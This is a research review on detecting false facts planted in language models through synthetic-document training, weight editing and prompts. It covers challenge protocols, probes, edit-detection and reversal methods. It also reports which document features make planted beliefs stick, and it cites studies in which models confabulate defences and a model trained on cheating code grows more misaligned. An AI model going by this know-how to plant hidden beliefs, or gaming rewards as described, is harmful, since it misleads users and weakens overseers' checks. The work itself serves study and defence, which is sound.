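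First principles help a model check some facts more than others. A model can work out that an inverse cube law of gravity is suspect, because planetary orbits depend on the exponent, but it can't use common sense to work out how Kansas voted. The warning is therefore a much harder test for egregious facts, which may explain part of the difference between the classes.

Asking the model to find the error was more effective. Slocum and colleagues took a reply that agreed with the implanted fact, asked the model to identify what was false in it, and then repeated the original question. Scores dropped substantially for egregious facts and less for more plausible ones. Attributing the text to another model sometimes worked better than attributing it to the model itself. The SDF model with the Kansas claim questioned whether the six-week abortion ban was still blocked by the courts, but then repeated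 that the amendment had passed.

Different protocols can give opposite results for the same implanted fact. The SDF model used the false inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the error in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. The model evidently still had the original knowledge, but the physics problems didn't prompt it to compare the two laws. This is a good reason for testers to include an error-finding task even when a model has kept its answer in response to plain doubt.

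In the debates, Claude 4 Sonnet pointed out contradictions that followed from the false fact and tried to persuade the model to give it up. SDF models often argued back and tried to convince Claude, citing supporting details from the description of the false world. But in the printed Kansas debate, Claude's challenge was weaker than the protocol suggests. Claude complained that a margin of 52% to 48% was too thin to have such immediate legal effects, but never said that voters had rejected the amendment. The model could therefore agree that the politics were complicated and still believe the false result. This is one example out of many, but it suggests checking what the opponent argued before treating a belief's survival as a sign that it is firmly held.

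Slocum and colleagues also gave the models outside facts incompatible with the implanted ones. The SDF models usually reconciled the two, often with a vague appeal to nuance. Adding up to ten distracting clauses to the question didn't reduce their scores either.

To check whether the models were simply playing along, the researchers told an unmodified model to pretend that each false fact was true. It did well on plain questions and poorly when asked to scrutinise its reasoning. They then set up situations in which the false answer would cause real harm. The pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the SDF model in these situations, for both subtle facts and events before the knowledge cutoff. Raising the stakes is a useful addition to the test because it can expose a fact that a model is only role-playing.

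Implanted facts were no easier to dislodge from models that knew about SDF. Slocum and colleagues trained some models on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about the technique before implanting the facts, and put the post in the system prompt of others. Among open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger ones accepted the implants at least as readily as smaller ones. Slocum and colleagues also fine-tuned the GPT-4.1 models, using conversations instead of documents, and the largest agreed especially strongly with the false facts. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones need to be tested separately.

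### Evidence moves both kinds of fact

Slocum and colleagues challenged the SDF models most effectively with evidence, using a simulated web search that returned a full description of the true world. This substantially reduced agreement with the implanted facts, much more than a warning or an argument did. The same description had less effect when a user supplied it, and the least when it appeared in the system prompt.

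Taken alone, that would look like weakness in the implants. But the researchers also ran the search in reverse, giving the *unmodified* model a page that described the false world. For each fact, let

r(implanted) = share of answers that switch to the true version when the SDF model reads evidence for it

r(genuine) = share of answers that switch to the false version when the unmodified model reads evidence for it

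For most kinds of fact, the unmodified model abandoned its existing knowledge when challenged about as readily as the SDF model abandoned implanted facts.

This is the closest the experiments come to a fair comparison, because both sides get the same topics and questions, with the evidence presented in the same way. For the cake claim, it amounts to showing a 450°F model a page about 350°F, and vice versa. The comparison supports the conclusion that a model can drop an implanted fact for reasons unrelated to the implant.

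It doesn't show that the two kinds of fact are equally firm. A challenge strong enough to overturn nearly everything can't reveal a moderate difference between them. The user's messages, which Slocum and colleagues graded by how confident and authoritative they sounded, could more easily reveal one. A tester could run those messages in both directions, starting with the least authoritative.

### More reasoning changed little

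If a model still has the true fact somewhere, more time to think might let it notice the conflict. Slocum and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and six facts: two egregious, two subtle and two about events before the cutoff. In every condition they told the model to consider how reliable its knowledge was and whether it contradicted anything else it knew. They varied the amount of reasoning in four ways:

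- asking for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps;
- asking for increasingly long and rigorous analysis;
- asking the model to think as if it had anything from 5 seconds to a full working day;
- forcing an exact number of reasoning tokens, by cutting long reasoning short and preventing the model from ending short reasoning early.

None of these challenges consistently reduced agreement with the implanted facts in any of the three classes. The researchers stopped at 1,200 tokens because the model had started to repeat itself. They found little effect even when the model saw full descriptions of both worlds and had to choose between them.

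The reasoning suggests why. The models mostly used the extra tokens to elaborate the position they had started with, and they switched from one version of a fact to the other in at most 10% of cases. When they did switch, they usually moved towards the truth on egregious facts and away from it on more plausible ones. In one case, Qwen mentioned that 350°F is common advice for cakes, compared it with 450°F, and settled on 450°F.

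In Lee's experiments with small models, some dropped more correct answers after a user's objection when they had more room to reply. The user there had disputed a particular answer, whereas Qwen had only a general instruction to be critical, so the two results don't contradict each other. A tester should therefore object to the answer and then vary how long the model can reason about the objection. Slocum and colleagues' limit of 1,200 tokens is short for that purpose. They suggest that training may not yet have taught reasoning models to question deeply held facts. If so, a model trained to do this could behave quite differently.

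### Between a prompt and a set of documents

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tests a hybrid of SDF and prompting. On the pushback test described above, facts from the hybrid held up better than those in an ordinary prompt but worse than those from SDF. Further training that rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning its source narrowed the gap with SDF but did not close it. Each method was tested on the same 25 facts, with eight attempts per fact. The main model was Qwen3-8B, and the trends were similar in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-2 7B.

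Facts about events after the cutoff were among the weakest for the hybrid, along with egregious ones. The model has no earlier answer to questions about those events, which suggests that contradiction with earlier knowledge isn't the only thing that makes a fact fragile. The study explains results from its other tests by proposing that a model with no knowledge of an event attributes the claim to the prompt, and the same may be happening here.

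A second test in the study challenges the fact less directly, by asking questions that assume the truth. If the implanted claim is that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, the user might mention that the city is on the Atlantic coast and ask which ferries have good views of its skyline. The model has to correct the user to stay consistent with the implanted fact. SDF again did best in every class of fact, while the additional training made the hybrid slightly worse. This type of question suits outside testers because it contains no explicit challenge, so a model that has learned to resist the words "Are you sure?" gets no cue to do so.

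### A good defence is not evidence of origin

The hybrid models argued for their facts as well as repeating them. One had a prompt claiming that Netflix was founded in 1998 in Los Gatos. When the user said that authoritative references stated the opposite, the model replied that there was no contradiction and that reputable sources confirmed the claim. In other answers, these models made up supporting authorities or dismissed the true account as out of date.

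Models can defend a belief they have held for only a moment. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) changed the internal activations of reasoning models while they read a request. In one example, the prompt asked for a haiku about a cellphone, and the injected activations came from a model preparing to write about a quark. Across the four models whose poems were easy to score, 95 of 96 replies were about the injected topic. When the prompt included a warning that named the real topic, only 3% of replies were about that topic alone.

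The models often explained the conflict away in their reasoning. In one 7-billion-parameter model, 46% of the reasoning traces that followed the explicit warning contained an invented story that the user had misspoken or changed their mind. Warnings that pointed out the truth less clearly produced such stories less often.

These beliefs were about what the user had asked for, and a belief about the boiling point of water might behave differently. The experiment also altered the model's activations while it read the prompt, which no method for implanting facts does. Still, it shows that a model can defend a belief fluently, giving reasons and resisting direct correction, even when nothing in its training supports that belief. A tester should therefore record whether the model keeps its answer and give no credit for how well it argues.

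### What the comparison with genuine knowledge supports

The evidence is strongest for facts written into an ordinary prompt. These survived in only a few percent of cases when Ma and colleagues expressed doubt, and they also did badly when a much larger model was tested with warnings and debate. Models don't reliably stick to genuine facts under pressure either, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to sycophancy alone.

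For facts edited into the weights, the evidence that a challenge can reveal implantation is weaker than the fall from 99.9% to 24.2% suggests. The best-known results come from one family of models and a challenge that partly dictates the model's concession, and the researchers didn't test matched genuine facts in the same way. For facts implanted through documents, none of these experiments shows that plausible ones are weaker than genuine knowledge. Egregious ones do weaken, but they also contradict the most existing knowledge, so their weakness could come from being implausible, being implanted, or both.

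Separating those causes requires the controls from the matched test set: natural errors, implanted truths and genuine facts that the model states with equal confidence. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true facts. Repeating the warning and the debate with those facts would show whether the model holds to implanted truths as firmly as to facts from pretraining.

Each protocol also needs a version aimed at genuine knowledge:

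| Protocol | Version for a genuine fact | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed doubt | Objects to 165°F for chicken in exactly the same words | How often the model drops it |
| Repeated contradiction | Rejects 165°F for ten turns | The turn at which the model first gives way |
| Warning | Tells an *unmodified* model that its training included something false, then asks about cakes | How often it abandons 350°F |
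| Request to find the error | Shows a text that correctly recommends 350°F and asks what is false in it | How often the model calls 350°F the error |
| Debate | Has the second model argue against 350°F | How often the model still says 350°F at the end |
| Longer reasoning | Gives the same instruction and length limits for 165°F | How often the answer changes as the limit rises |

A control using the true claim matters most when the prompt asks the model to find an error, because that prompt assumes there is one. The model may comply by picking out the most prominent claim in the text, whether or not it is true. If it rejects the implanted 450°F in 60% of trials and the true 350°F in 50%, its rejection rate is only 10 points higher for the implanted claim.

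Debate is the hardest test to repeat fairly on a true fact, because an opponent arguing against 350°F has to make something up and may do it badly or refuse. The model's natural errors are a better control. If the model gives up its own mistakes about cooking as readily as it gives up the implanted 450°F, the debate doesn't distinguish implanted facts from other false beliefs.

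## Why edited facts give way and document-trained facts often do not

When a model edited to say 450°F goes back to 350°F after a challenge, the old answer comes either from the challenge itself or from weights that the edit did not change. ROME changes one matrix and MEMIT changes a handful, so most of the pretrained weights stay the same. Researchers have looked inside edited models to find where the old answer comes from and why it doesn't normally appear.

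### What happens inside a model that reverts

Xie and colleagues studied prefixes that make an edited model return to its old answer. They ran edited versions of Llama 3 8B and of Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion weights, with and without such a prefix. For example, a model edited to name Donald Trump completes "The President of the United States is" with the new answer, but gives the old answer when the same words follow a prefix about Joe Biden.

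The researchers copied one of the model's internal vectors from the challenged run into the normal run, at one token and one layer, and let the model finish from there. If the probabilities of the answers change, the copied vector must have caused it. They did this at two tokens:

- the last token of the subject ("States"), where the model collects what it knows about the subject;
- the last token of the prompt ("is"), from which it predicts the next word.

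Copying at "States" took effect in the early layers, where it made the new answer less probable, while copying at "is" took effect in the later layers and made the old answer more probable than the new one.

To see what the vectors contained, the researchers used the *logit lens*, which reads a vector from the middle of the model as if it had come out of the final layer. It calculates

P(t | h) = softmax(W_U h)

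where h is the vector, t is a token and W_U is the matrix that normally turns the model's final vector into a score for every token. At the subject's last token, the new answer built up more weakly in the challenged run, for example in layers 5 to 15 of Llama. The old answer still ranked below it there. The prefix therefore seems to weaken the edit at the token where ROME and MEMIT apply it, without rebuilding the old fact in the same place.

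The old answer arrives later, through attention. An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel, each bringing in its own selection of information from earlier tokens. Some attention blocks in the later layers made the old answer more probable, while the MLPs made it less so. When Xie and colleagues set the output of those attention blocks to zero and repeated the copying, the old answer no longer overtook the new one. They then left the prefix in place and removed only the heads that most clearly promoted the old answer:

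| Model and editor | Old answer: before → after removing heads | New answer: before → after removing heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ROME | 57% → 36% | 16% → 21% |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 57% → 37% | 16% → 18% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ROME | 58% → 37% | 12% → 18% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MEMIT | 58% → 32% | 12% → 26% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, ROME | 56% → 40% | 14% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, MEMIT | 55% → 37% | 14% → 22% |

The heads contribute to reversion but don't account for all of it, because the old answer remains the more probable of the two in every row.

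Xie and colleagues say that the heads hold the original knowledge, but this is less clear. Every prefix names or describes the old answer, so a head could be copying "Biden" from a few words earlier. Unedited models also tend to repeat whatever name has just appeared in the context. A good control would be to give an unedited model a prefix about a false answer and see whether the same heads promote that answer.

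This objection applies less to a smaller experiment on *unlearning*, which is training a model to stop giving certain information. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B to refuse questions about chosen subjects, then searched automatically for a string of text that made it answer again. Such a string doesn't have to contain the answer. They found late attention heads that promoted the supposedly forgotten answer, and removing the most influential 10% of the directions in which those heads write lowered the answer's probability from 54% to 29%. The experiment used a different kind of training and only 50 questions, selected because the method worked on them, but it suggests that late attention can bring out stored facts as well as copy names.

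The same process may explain why edited facts fail when a user expresses doubt, but the experiments don't test this. Their prefixes don't include objections like "Are you sure?", which contain no name for the heads to copy.

### One mask that reverses many edits

*One Mask to Rule Them All* asks a related question: what keeps an edit in place when nothing is challenging it? Its method is to look for weights that every edit depends on. If Ŵ is the matrix after an edit, the researchers replace it with

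Ŵ ⊙ K

where K is a grid of ones and zeros of the same shape and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. A one keeps a weight and a zero removes it. For ROME, they trained a single K on 3,000 separate edits, each with its own Ŵ. The training rewarded K for making the old answer more probable than the new one, for removing few weights, and for keeping the model's output close to that of the unedited model. They then applied it to 1,700 edits it had not seen. For MEMIT, they trained on one batch of 1,000 edits and tested on another.

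| Editor and model | Weights removed from the layer | Unseen edits reversed | Top answer matches the unedited model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

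"Reversed" only means that the old answer is more probable than the new one, which could happen if the mask merely broke the edit. The last column is more important because it shows that, in most cases, the masked model's top answer matched the unedited model's.

A single mask can't contain the old answers to 1,700 facts it wasn't trained on, so those answers must still be in the model. However, the mask could have learned something cruder, such as a preference for common answers, because the test facts use the same ten relations as the training facts and have only 204 different true answers. The researchers checked for this by trying the ROME mask on ten new relations. It still reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL but only 59% in Llama 3.2, so some of its success probably depends on the kind of fact.

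They also applied the mask while ROME was making new edits, and the share of successful edits fell from 98% to 38%. ROME evidently relies on something the mask blocks, though more than a third of edits still succeeded with the mask applied. Removing a random 10% of the same weights would show how much of the drop comes from damaging the layer ROME edits.

In GPT-2 XL, ROME changed the weights that the mask removes by only about a tenth as much as the average weight in the matrix, so the mask doesn't simply undo the largest changes. This suggests that it blocks a route many edits use to reach the later layers, rather than deleting each edit.

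### Suppressing a fact without erasing it

*One Mask to Rule Them All* argues that an edit writes an unusually strong signal, which later attention blocks pick up at the expense of the original fact. The researchers measured how much each block adds to the answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer added 4.55 for a ROME edit, compared with 0.13 for an original fact in the unedited model, and attention's contribution jumped soon after that layer. In Llama 3.2, the edited layer added only slightly more than usual, but attention contributed much more in layers 19 to 21. Later MLPs behaved much as they had before the edit. With the mask in place, the jump in attention's contribution disappeared.

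The mask experiments are causal evidence that the old fact survives. The role of attention in suppressing it is an inference from measurements in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2, since the researchers didn't analyse Qwen's internals. The mask removes the signal at its source, so the attention that signal attracts would disappear whether or not that attention suppressed the old answer. Settling this would require reducing the attention directly while leaving the edited weights in place.

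The two studies used different prompts, which may explain why late attention brings in the new answer in one and the old answer in the other. Perhaps late attention passes on whatever stands out most in the context, which is the edit when the question comes by itself and the prefix when the question has one. Running both experiments on the same model would test this guess.

Either way, an edited model can hold two answers at once, which also helps explain why edits often fail to change related facts. The evidence covers ROME and MEMIT. The mask experiments didn't include AlphaEdit, which changes weights in a similar way, or meta-learned editors such as MEND.

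### Confident when asked, weak when disputed

If the edit's signal is unusually strong, the model should give the new answer an unusually high probability. *One Mask to Rule Them All* reports this pattern in GPT-2 XL. The mean probability was 0.045 for original facts before editing, compared with 0.87 for new answers after editing with ROME and 0.61 with MEMIT. Llama 3.2's probabilities changed in the same direction, but all were below 0.001.

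The 0.045 figure exaggerates the contrast, because it probably includes many facts that GPT-2 XL never knew. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul et al., 2025) used facts that the unedited models did know, so its baseline is fairer. EMMET, in the table, is a version of ROME that edits facts in batches.

| Model | Known facts, unedited | EMMET | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
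|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Edited facts have unusually high probabilities because the editor, when it searches for a vector that produces the new answer, keeps raising that answer's probability long after it has become the model's first choice. When Gupta and colleagues stopped the search as soon as the new answer ranked first, most of the probabilities fell to between 0.33 and 0.61, about the level of known facts. Stopping early also made editing faster and preserved more of the edits after 10,000 had been made. Someone who wants better edits therefore has good reason to stop early, and would unintentionally remove the high probability that helps reveal an implanted fact.

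Many edits in a row can amplify the signal in another way. Gupta and colleagues found that the edited matrices in Llama 3 8B grew as edits accumulated, reaching more than ten times their original size with MEMIT and about twice their original size with AlphaEdit. Larger matrices produce larger outputs, which outweigh those from the rest of the model.

An edit can make the new answer so strong that the model also gives it where it makes no sense. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) used ROME to edit GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and found that the new answer had an average probability of 41% on multi-hop questions, even though it usually couldn't be the right answer to them. For example, if an edit had moved the Space Needle to Paris, the model might say "Paris" when asked what currency visitors need. A tester can therefore ask a related question that the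 suspected answer doesn't fit, such as how long a cake should cool when the suspected answer is "450". If the model still says "450", it has probably been edited.

A model is normally more likely to keep an answer when challenged if it is confident in that answer. In Lee's experiments with small models, the correct answers that a model dropped tended to be ones it had been less sure of. This pattern could fail for edited facts, because a high probability on the direct question doesn't show that many other contexts also lead to the answer. An edited fact with a probability of 0.98 might be reachable from only a few contexts, while a genuine fact at 0.5 might be reachable from dozens.

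A tester who matches facts on confidence will compare an edited fact at 0.98 with the genuine facts the model is surest of, which should hold best when challenged. If the edited fact gives way and the genuine ones hold, that is stronger evidence that the fact was implanted than if the model's first answer had been hesitant. None of these studies measured confidence and hold rate on the same edited facts, so it isn't known how often confidence fails to predict whether an edited fact will hold.

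### What makes documents implant a fact deeply

Training on synthetic documents requires the model to produce 450°F in thousands of different contexts, so making that answer more probable after one phrase wouldn't be enough.

Slocum and colleagues tested which features of the documents matter by changing one at a time and retraining the model, mostly Llama 3.3 70B.

| What they changed | Effect on the implanted fact |
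|---|---|
| More varied documents, same total number | Little change on direct questions, much wider use of the fact in other tasks |
| Fewer contradictions with the description of the false world | Large improvement |
| Clearer and more direct statements of the claim | Large improvement |
| More realistic documents | Much smaller effect |
| Famous, invented or no experts and institutions | No difference |
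| Everyday language instead of technical language | Somewhat weaker on some tests |

The results for realism and experts are surprising if one thinks of the model as a reader who decides whom to trust. Slocum and colleagues also put a warning at the top of every document, stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. This weakened the implant for egregious facts but made little or no difference for more plausible ones, even when the warning listed the false details. The model easily recognised that these documents were false when the researchers asked about them, but training on them still changed its answers.

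One kind of label did prevent implantation. The researchers trained a model on conversations with a system prompt that labelled the facts as false and instructed the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed that prompt, the model no longer gave the false answers. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers, though this is a guess based on its behaviour.

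A mathematically simple change to a model's weights can implant a fact firmly if the training behind it covers enough contexts. Slocum and colleagues normally used adapters of rank 64, but they also tried rank 1, which adds just one column times one row to a matrix, the same form as a ROME edit. The rank-1 implant was much weaker after one pass through the documents, but strong after ten. The comparison with ROME is loose, because adapters usually change many matrices and ROME changes only one.

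Editors, by contrast, have trouble with context. When Slocum and colleagues split their false stories into single sentences for AlphaEdit, short ones such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" didn't identify the amendment, so the model couldn't connect them. Longer sentences tie the new answer to their wording as well as to the subject, because the editor takes its key from the vector at the subject's last token, which also reflects all the words before it.

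Other experiments support the value of context. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* found that presenting new knowledge through stories helped with every dataset and training method it tried. The hybrid in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* trains a model on documents about many facts, but not the fact under test, which appears only in the prompt. On simple questions, the model acted on the new fact 65% of the time after training on 100 other facts, and 86% of the time after training on 10,000. The model seems to learn a general habit of accepting what the prompt states. This could be why its facts give way under pushback more than those from SDF, which have thousands of documents of their own.

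The document experiments show what kind of training data causes a fact to spread and last, but not what the data does inside the model. The natural explanation is that the data gives the model many routes to the answer, and Slocum and colleagues suggest something similar. Confirming this would take something like Xie and colleagues' copying experiment on an SDF model.

### Why conflict with basic knowledge still weakens a fact

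Egregious facts are the exception to much of this, and they do worse in several tests. Plausible facts took hold with somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, while scores for egregious facts kept improving up to 40,000. For plausible facts, repeating 2,000 documents many times worked about as well as using 40,000 different ones, but for one egregious fact it cut the score from 80% to 50%. The warning labels also hurt only egregious facts.

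Egregious facts trained through documents probably give way because the documents have to override an old answer as well as teach a new one. The model has learned the true law of gravity through orbits, tides, satellites and school exercises, and the documents can't cover all of those. When a challenge asks the model to reason from first principles, the model draws on what the documents missed. This explanation fits the gravity model's ability to pick out its implanted law as false.

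*Shallow Beliefs* suggests that old associations can survive even when a model passes every challenge. Llama 3.3 70B adopted the favourable view of reward hacking in the study's documents and kept it through hostile prompts, self-criticism and debate. The researchers then trained the model on coding problems that rewarded cheating. If the new view had replaced the old link between cheating and bad intentions, the model should have learned to cheat without becoming more misaligned in other ways. But its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs of a model not trained on the documents.

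In a second experiment, the documents linked reward hacking to particular, previously unrelated ethical views. Models trained on these documents expressed those views after learning to cheat. The researchers conclude that, at the scale they tested, SDF adds new associations more reliably than it overrides existing ones. They suspect that misalignment rose after the first set of documents because training on them strengthened the existing link between reward hacking and misalignment, which outweighed any protective effect.

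This result is about an attitude towards cheating, so it may not carry over to a fact about ovens. But it suggests another test. Someone who can train the cake model could fine-tune it on ordinary cookery text that never gives an oven temperature, then ask it for the temperature again. If it answered 350°F more often than after the same amount of training on unrelated text, the old answer would still have been in the model, even if the model had consistently answered 450°F when challenged.

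## Reading the model's internal states alongside its answers

A model trained on 40,000 documents about hot ovens may keep answering 450°F however a tester rewords the question, objects or debates it. A tester with access to the model's internals can still examine its weights, its activations and the probabilities behind its answers, and can sometimes compare it with an earlier version. These methods give good evidence about facts implanted with an editor such as ROME, but for facts learned from documents, most of the useful evidence requires the earlier version.

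### Telling edited facts from unedited ones

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) sets the task of deciding whether a fact that a model states came from pretraining or from an editor. The researchers made 1,000 edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with each of four editors, and kept the edits for which the model also gave the new answer to a paraphrase. Their scores therefore cover only edits that had already passed the easiest behavioural test.

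For each fact they gave the model the paraphrase and recorded two things:

- the activation vector from the last layer at the prompt's last token;
- the 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token.

They used these to train AdaBoost, a classifier that combines many small decision trees, on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts. They scored it with

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of flagged facts that someone had edited, and R is the share of edited facts that the classifier flagged. Guessing scores about 50%. The classifier scored between 46% and 50% when the researchers took the same measurements from the unedited models, so the two groups of facts didn't differ before the edits. The table gives F1 scores for GPT-J, in percent.

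| Editor | zsRE | CounterFact | CounterFact, probabilities only | CounterFact, after training on zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 | 89.2 | 89.6 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 | 75.6 | 76.8 |
| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 | 76.5 | – |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 | 65.2 | 25.9 |

Edits made with ROME and MEMIT are easier to detect than those made with MEND and MALMEN, largely because ROME and MEMIT make the new answer unusually probable. MEND also raises the probabilities of unedited facts, and MALMEN raises those of edited facts only slightly. Leaving out the activations improved the MEND score from 59% to 77%, perhaps because 126 examples are too few to learn from thousands of activation values.

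A tester who doesn't know which facts someone edited has no examples from the suspect model to train a classifier on. The researchers instead edited the original model, trained the classifier on those edits, and applied it to a fine-tuned version. For ROME edits to zsRE facts in an instruction-tuned GPT-2 XL, F1 was 95%, only slightly below the 96.6% reached when the training examples came from the same model as the test. The last column of the table shows a harder test, in which the training facts also came from a different dataset. ROME and MEMIT edits remained detectable, but the classifier missed most MALMEN edits in GPT-J and nearly all of them in GPT-2 XL, where F1 was 6.8%.

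The classifier also has to train on edits from the same editor that was used on the model, and the tester may not know which one that was. An editor that stops early, as Gupta and colleagues recommend, would probably leave edits that are harder to find. The experiments didn't include fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the classifier would detect facts implanted by training on documents.

### Naming an edit and undoing it

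The classifier can test only the facts a tester thinks to ask about. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead look for the edit in the weights, so they don't need a list of suspect facts. Their method, EditScope, trains a model to output the answer introduced by the edit when the model contains the edited weight matrix.

1. The researchers make 600 known edits, one at a time, and save the edited matrix from each.
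2. They insert one of these matrices into the model and feed in five meaningless tokens, which stay the same throughout.
3. They train the other weights in that layer until the model outputs the new answer belonging to whichever matrix it contains.
4. They insert a matrix from an edit the model has not seen and read the output.

For ROME edits, this method identified the new answer 99% of the time in GPT-2 XL, 98% in GPT-J, 96% in Llama 3 8B and 91% in Qwen2.5 7B. Accuracy on kinds of fact absent from training was between 87% and nearly 100%. Given a cake model edited with ROME, the method could produce "450" before anyone mentioned cakes. However, the tester needs the original model to make the 600 practice edits, and could then simply subtract the original matrix from the suspect one instead.

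Undoing an edit doesn't require any practice edits. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces, each a column times a row, in order of size:

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

This is the singular value decomposition. A ROME edit is also a column times a row, and a strong one, so it should appear among the largest pieces. In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece pointed in almost the same direction as the edit (a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction). In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several pieces. Youssef and colleagues removed up to 15 of the largest pieces from 310 edited matrices and compared the model's next token with the original and edited outputs. The table gives the results for the number of removed pieces that worked best.

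| Model | Pieces removed | Original output returned | Edited output remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

This reversion has fewer possible explanations than one that follows a challenge. Nobody has mentioned 350°F or objected to the model's answer, so the model can't be copying the old answer or changing its answer to agree with the user. Llama 3 did about as well on six standard language and knowledge tests after the removal as before it, so the procedure doesn't seem to work by damaging the model's general abilities. The mask in *One Mask to Rule Them All* also brings back old answers, but training it required thousands of known edits.

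The same procedure gives a rough sign of whether someone has edited a matrix. The researchers took 100 passages of unrelated text, removed between 0 and 15 pieces of the matrix, and counted how many different continuations each passage produced. With GPT-J, the average was 2.46 for edited matrices and 1.37 for unedited ones. With Llama 3, the gap was smaller, 1.84 against 1.36. A tester would need to know how many continuations are normal for the model being tested.

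A tester who can't change the weights can try to recover the old answer with a prompt. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) train a reusable prefix that steers an edited model towards the answers it gave before editing. The prefix can be ordinary text, so it works through a standard chat interface. But the method also improved factual recall in unedited models, by 53.9% relative to asking normally. If a prefix changes a model's answer from 450°F to 350°F, the model may have been edited, or the prefix may have helped an unedited model correct its own mistake.

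### Truth probes on facts from documents

Fine-tuning on documents usually changes many matrices a little, so there may be no single strong piece to remove. Another approach is to ask whether the model's activations treat the claim as true. A truth probe does this with logistic regression:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the activation vector at the end of a statement, and w and b are learned from statements already known to be true or false. The probe amounts to a single direction in activation space, with true statements towards one end and false ones towards the other.

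Slocum and colleagues trained such probes on layer 35 of Llama 3.3 70B, using 200 general-knowledge questions. They then completed questions about each implanted fact, once with the implanted answer and once with the true one. An implant counted as successful if the probe classified the implanted version as true *and* the original version as false. Most facts implanted through synthetic documents met this criterion, except the most egregious, so a standard probe would classify the implanted 450°F as true and the original 350°F as false.

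Facts in a system prompt mostly met the standard too, although the model abandoned them under warnings and debate. A "true" reading evidently reflects how the model treats a claim in its present context, and is a poor guide to whether the model will keep the claim when someone disputes it.

The researchers then looked for any direction that separated the implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones on 59 of these 60 topics, tested it on the remaining topic, and repeated this until each topic had been left out once. This *adversarial* probe is much more likely than a standard one to detect an implanted falsehood, because its training includes others of the same kind.

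The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all of those about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before the cutoff. These are the plausible facts, which also tend to survive a challenge, so the probe is least helpful where the tester most needs it. Slocum and colleagues call the missed facts "linearly indiscriminable" from genuine knowledge. That is a strong claim to base on one kind of probe at one layer, and a probe trained on more topics might find some of these facts.

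### Why a detectable difference is not disbelief

Implanted facts differ from genuine ones in several ways unrelated to belief, and a probe can separate the two using any regular difference between them. A probe's success therefore doesn't show that the model represents the implanted claim as false.

The wording of the training documents can also affect a model's activations. Slocum and colleagues found that their synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text did. They also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features, each active on only a few inputs, to examine an adversarial probe. The probe relied partly on features for truth and falsehood, but also on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios and to how normal a text is. A model could therefore treat the implanted oven temperature of 450°F as true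 in every situation and still have activations that reflect the excited tone of the documents.

The 20 implanted truths partly guard against this. They also came from synthetic documents, so a probe that only detected synthetic training would misclassify them as false. Leaving them out of the probe's training made it better at detecting falsehoods about events before the cutoff, but it still missed some of these and all the falsehoods about later events.

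That improvement is contamination in a study of belief, but it is useful to a tester who wants to know where a fact came from, because the tester is looking for traces of synthetic training. A truth probe can't detect implanted facts that are true, even in principle, so the tester should instead train the probe to separate *implanted* facts from *learned* ones. Both groups should include true and false facts so that falsehood can't serve as a shortcut.

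Either probe needs known implants in the same model, so the tester has to fine-tune a copy of the suspect model on their own documents. An attacker's documents may have a different style, and a probe that learned to recognise the tester's style might miss the attacker's implants.

### When the model learned a fact

Implanted facts are usually added late in training, and this timing might leave a trace. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) gave 16,000 famous people meaningless aliases, so that nothing from pretraining could help the model, and divided the people into six groups. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on questions and answers about each group in turn. They then asked the model what each alias meant, a question that had not appeared in training, and trained probes on its activations.

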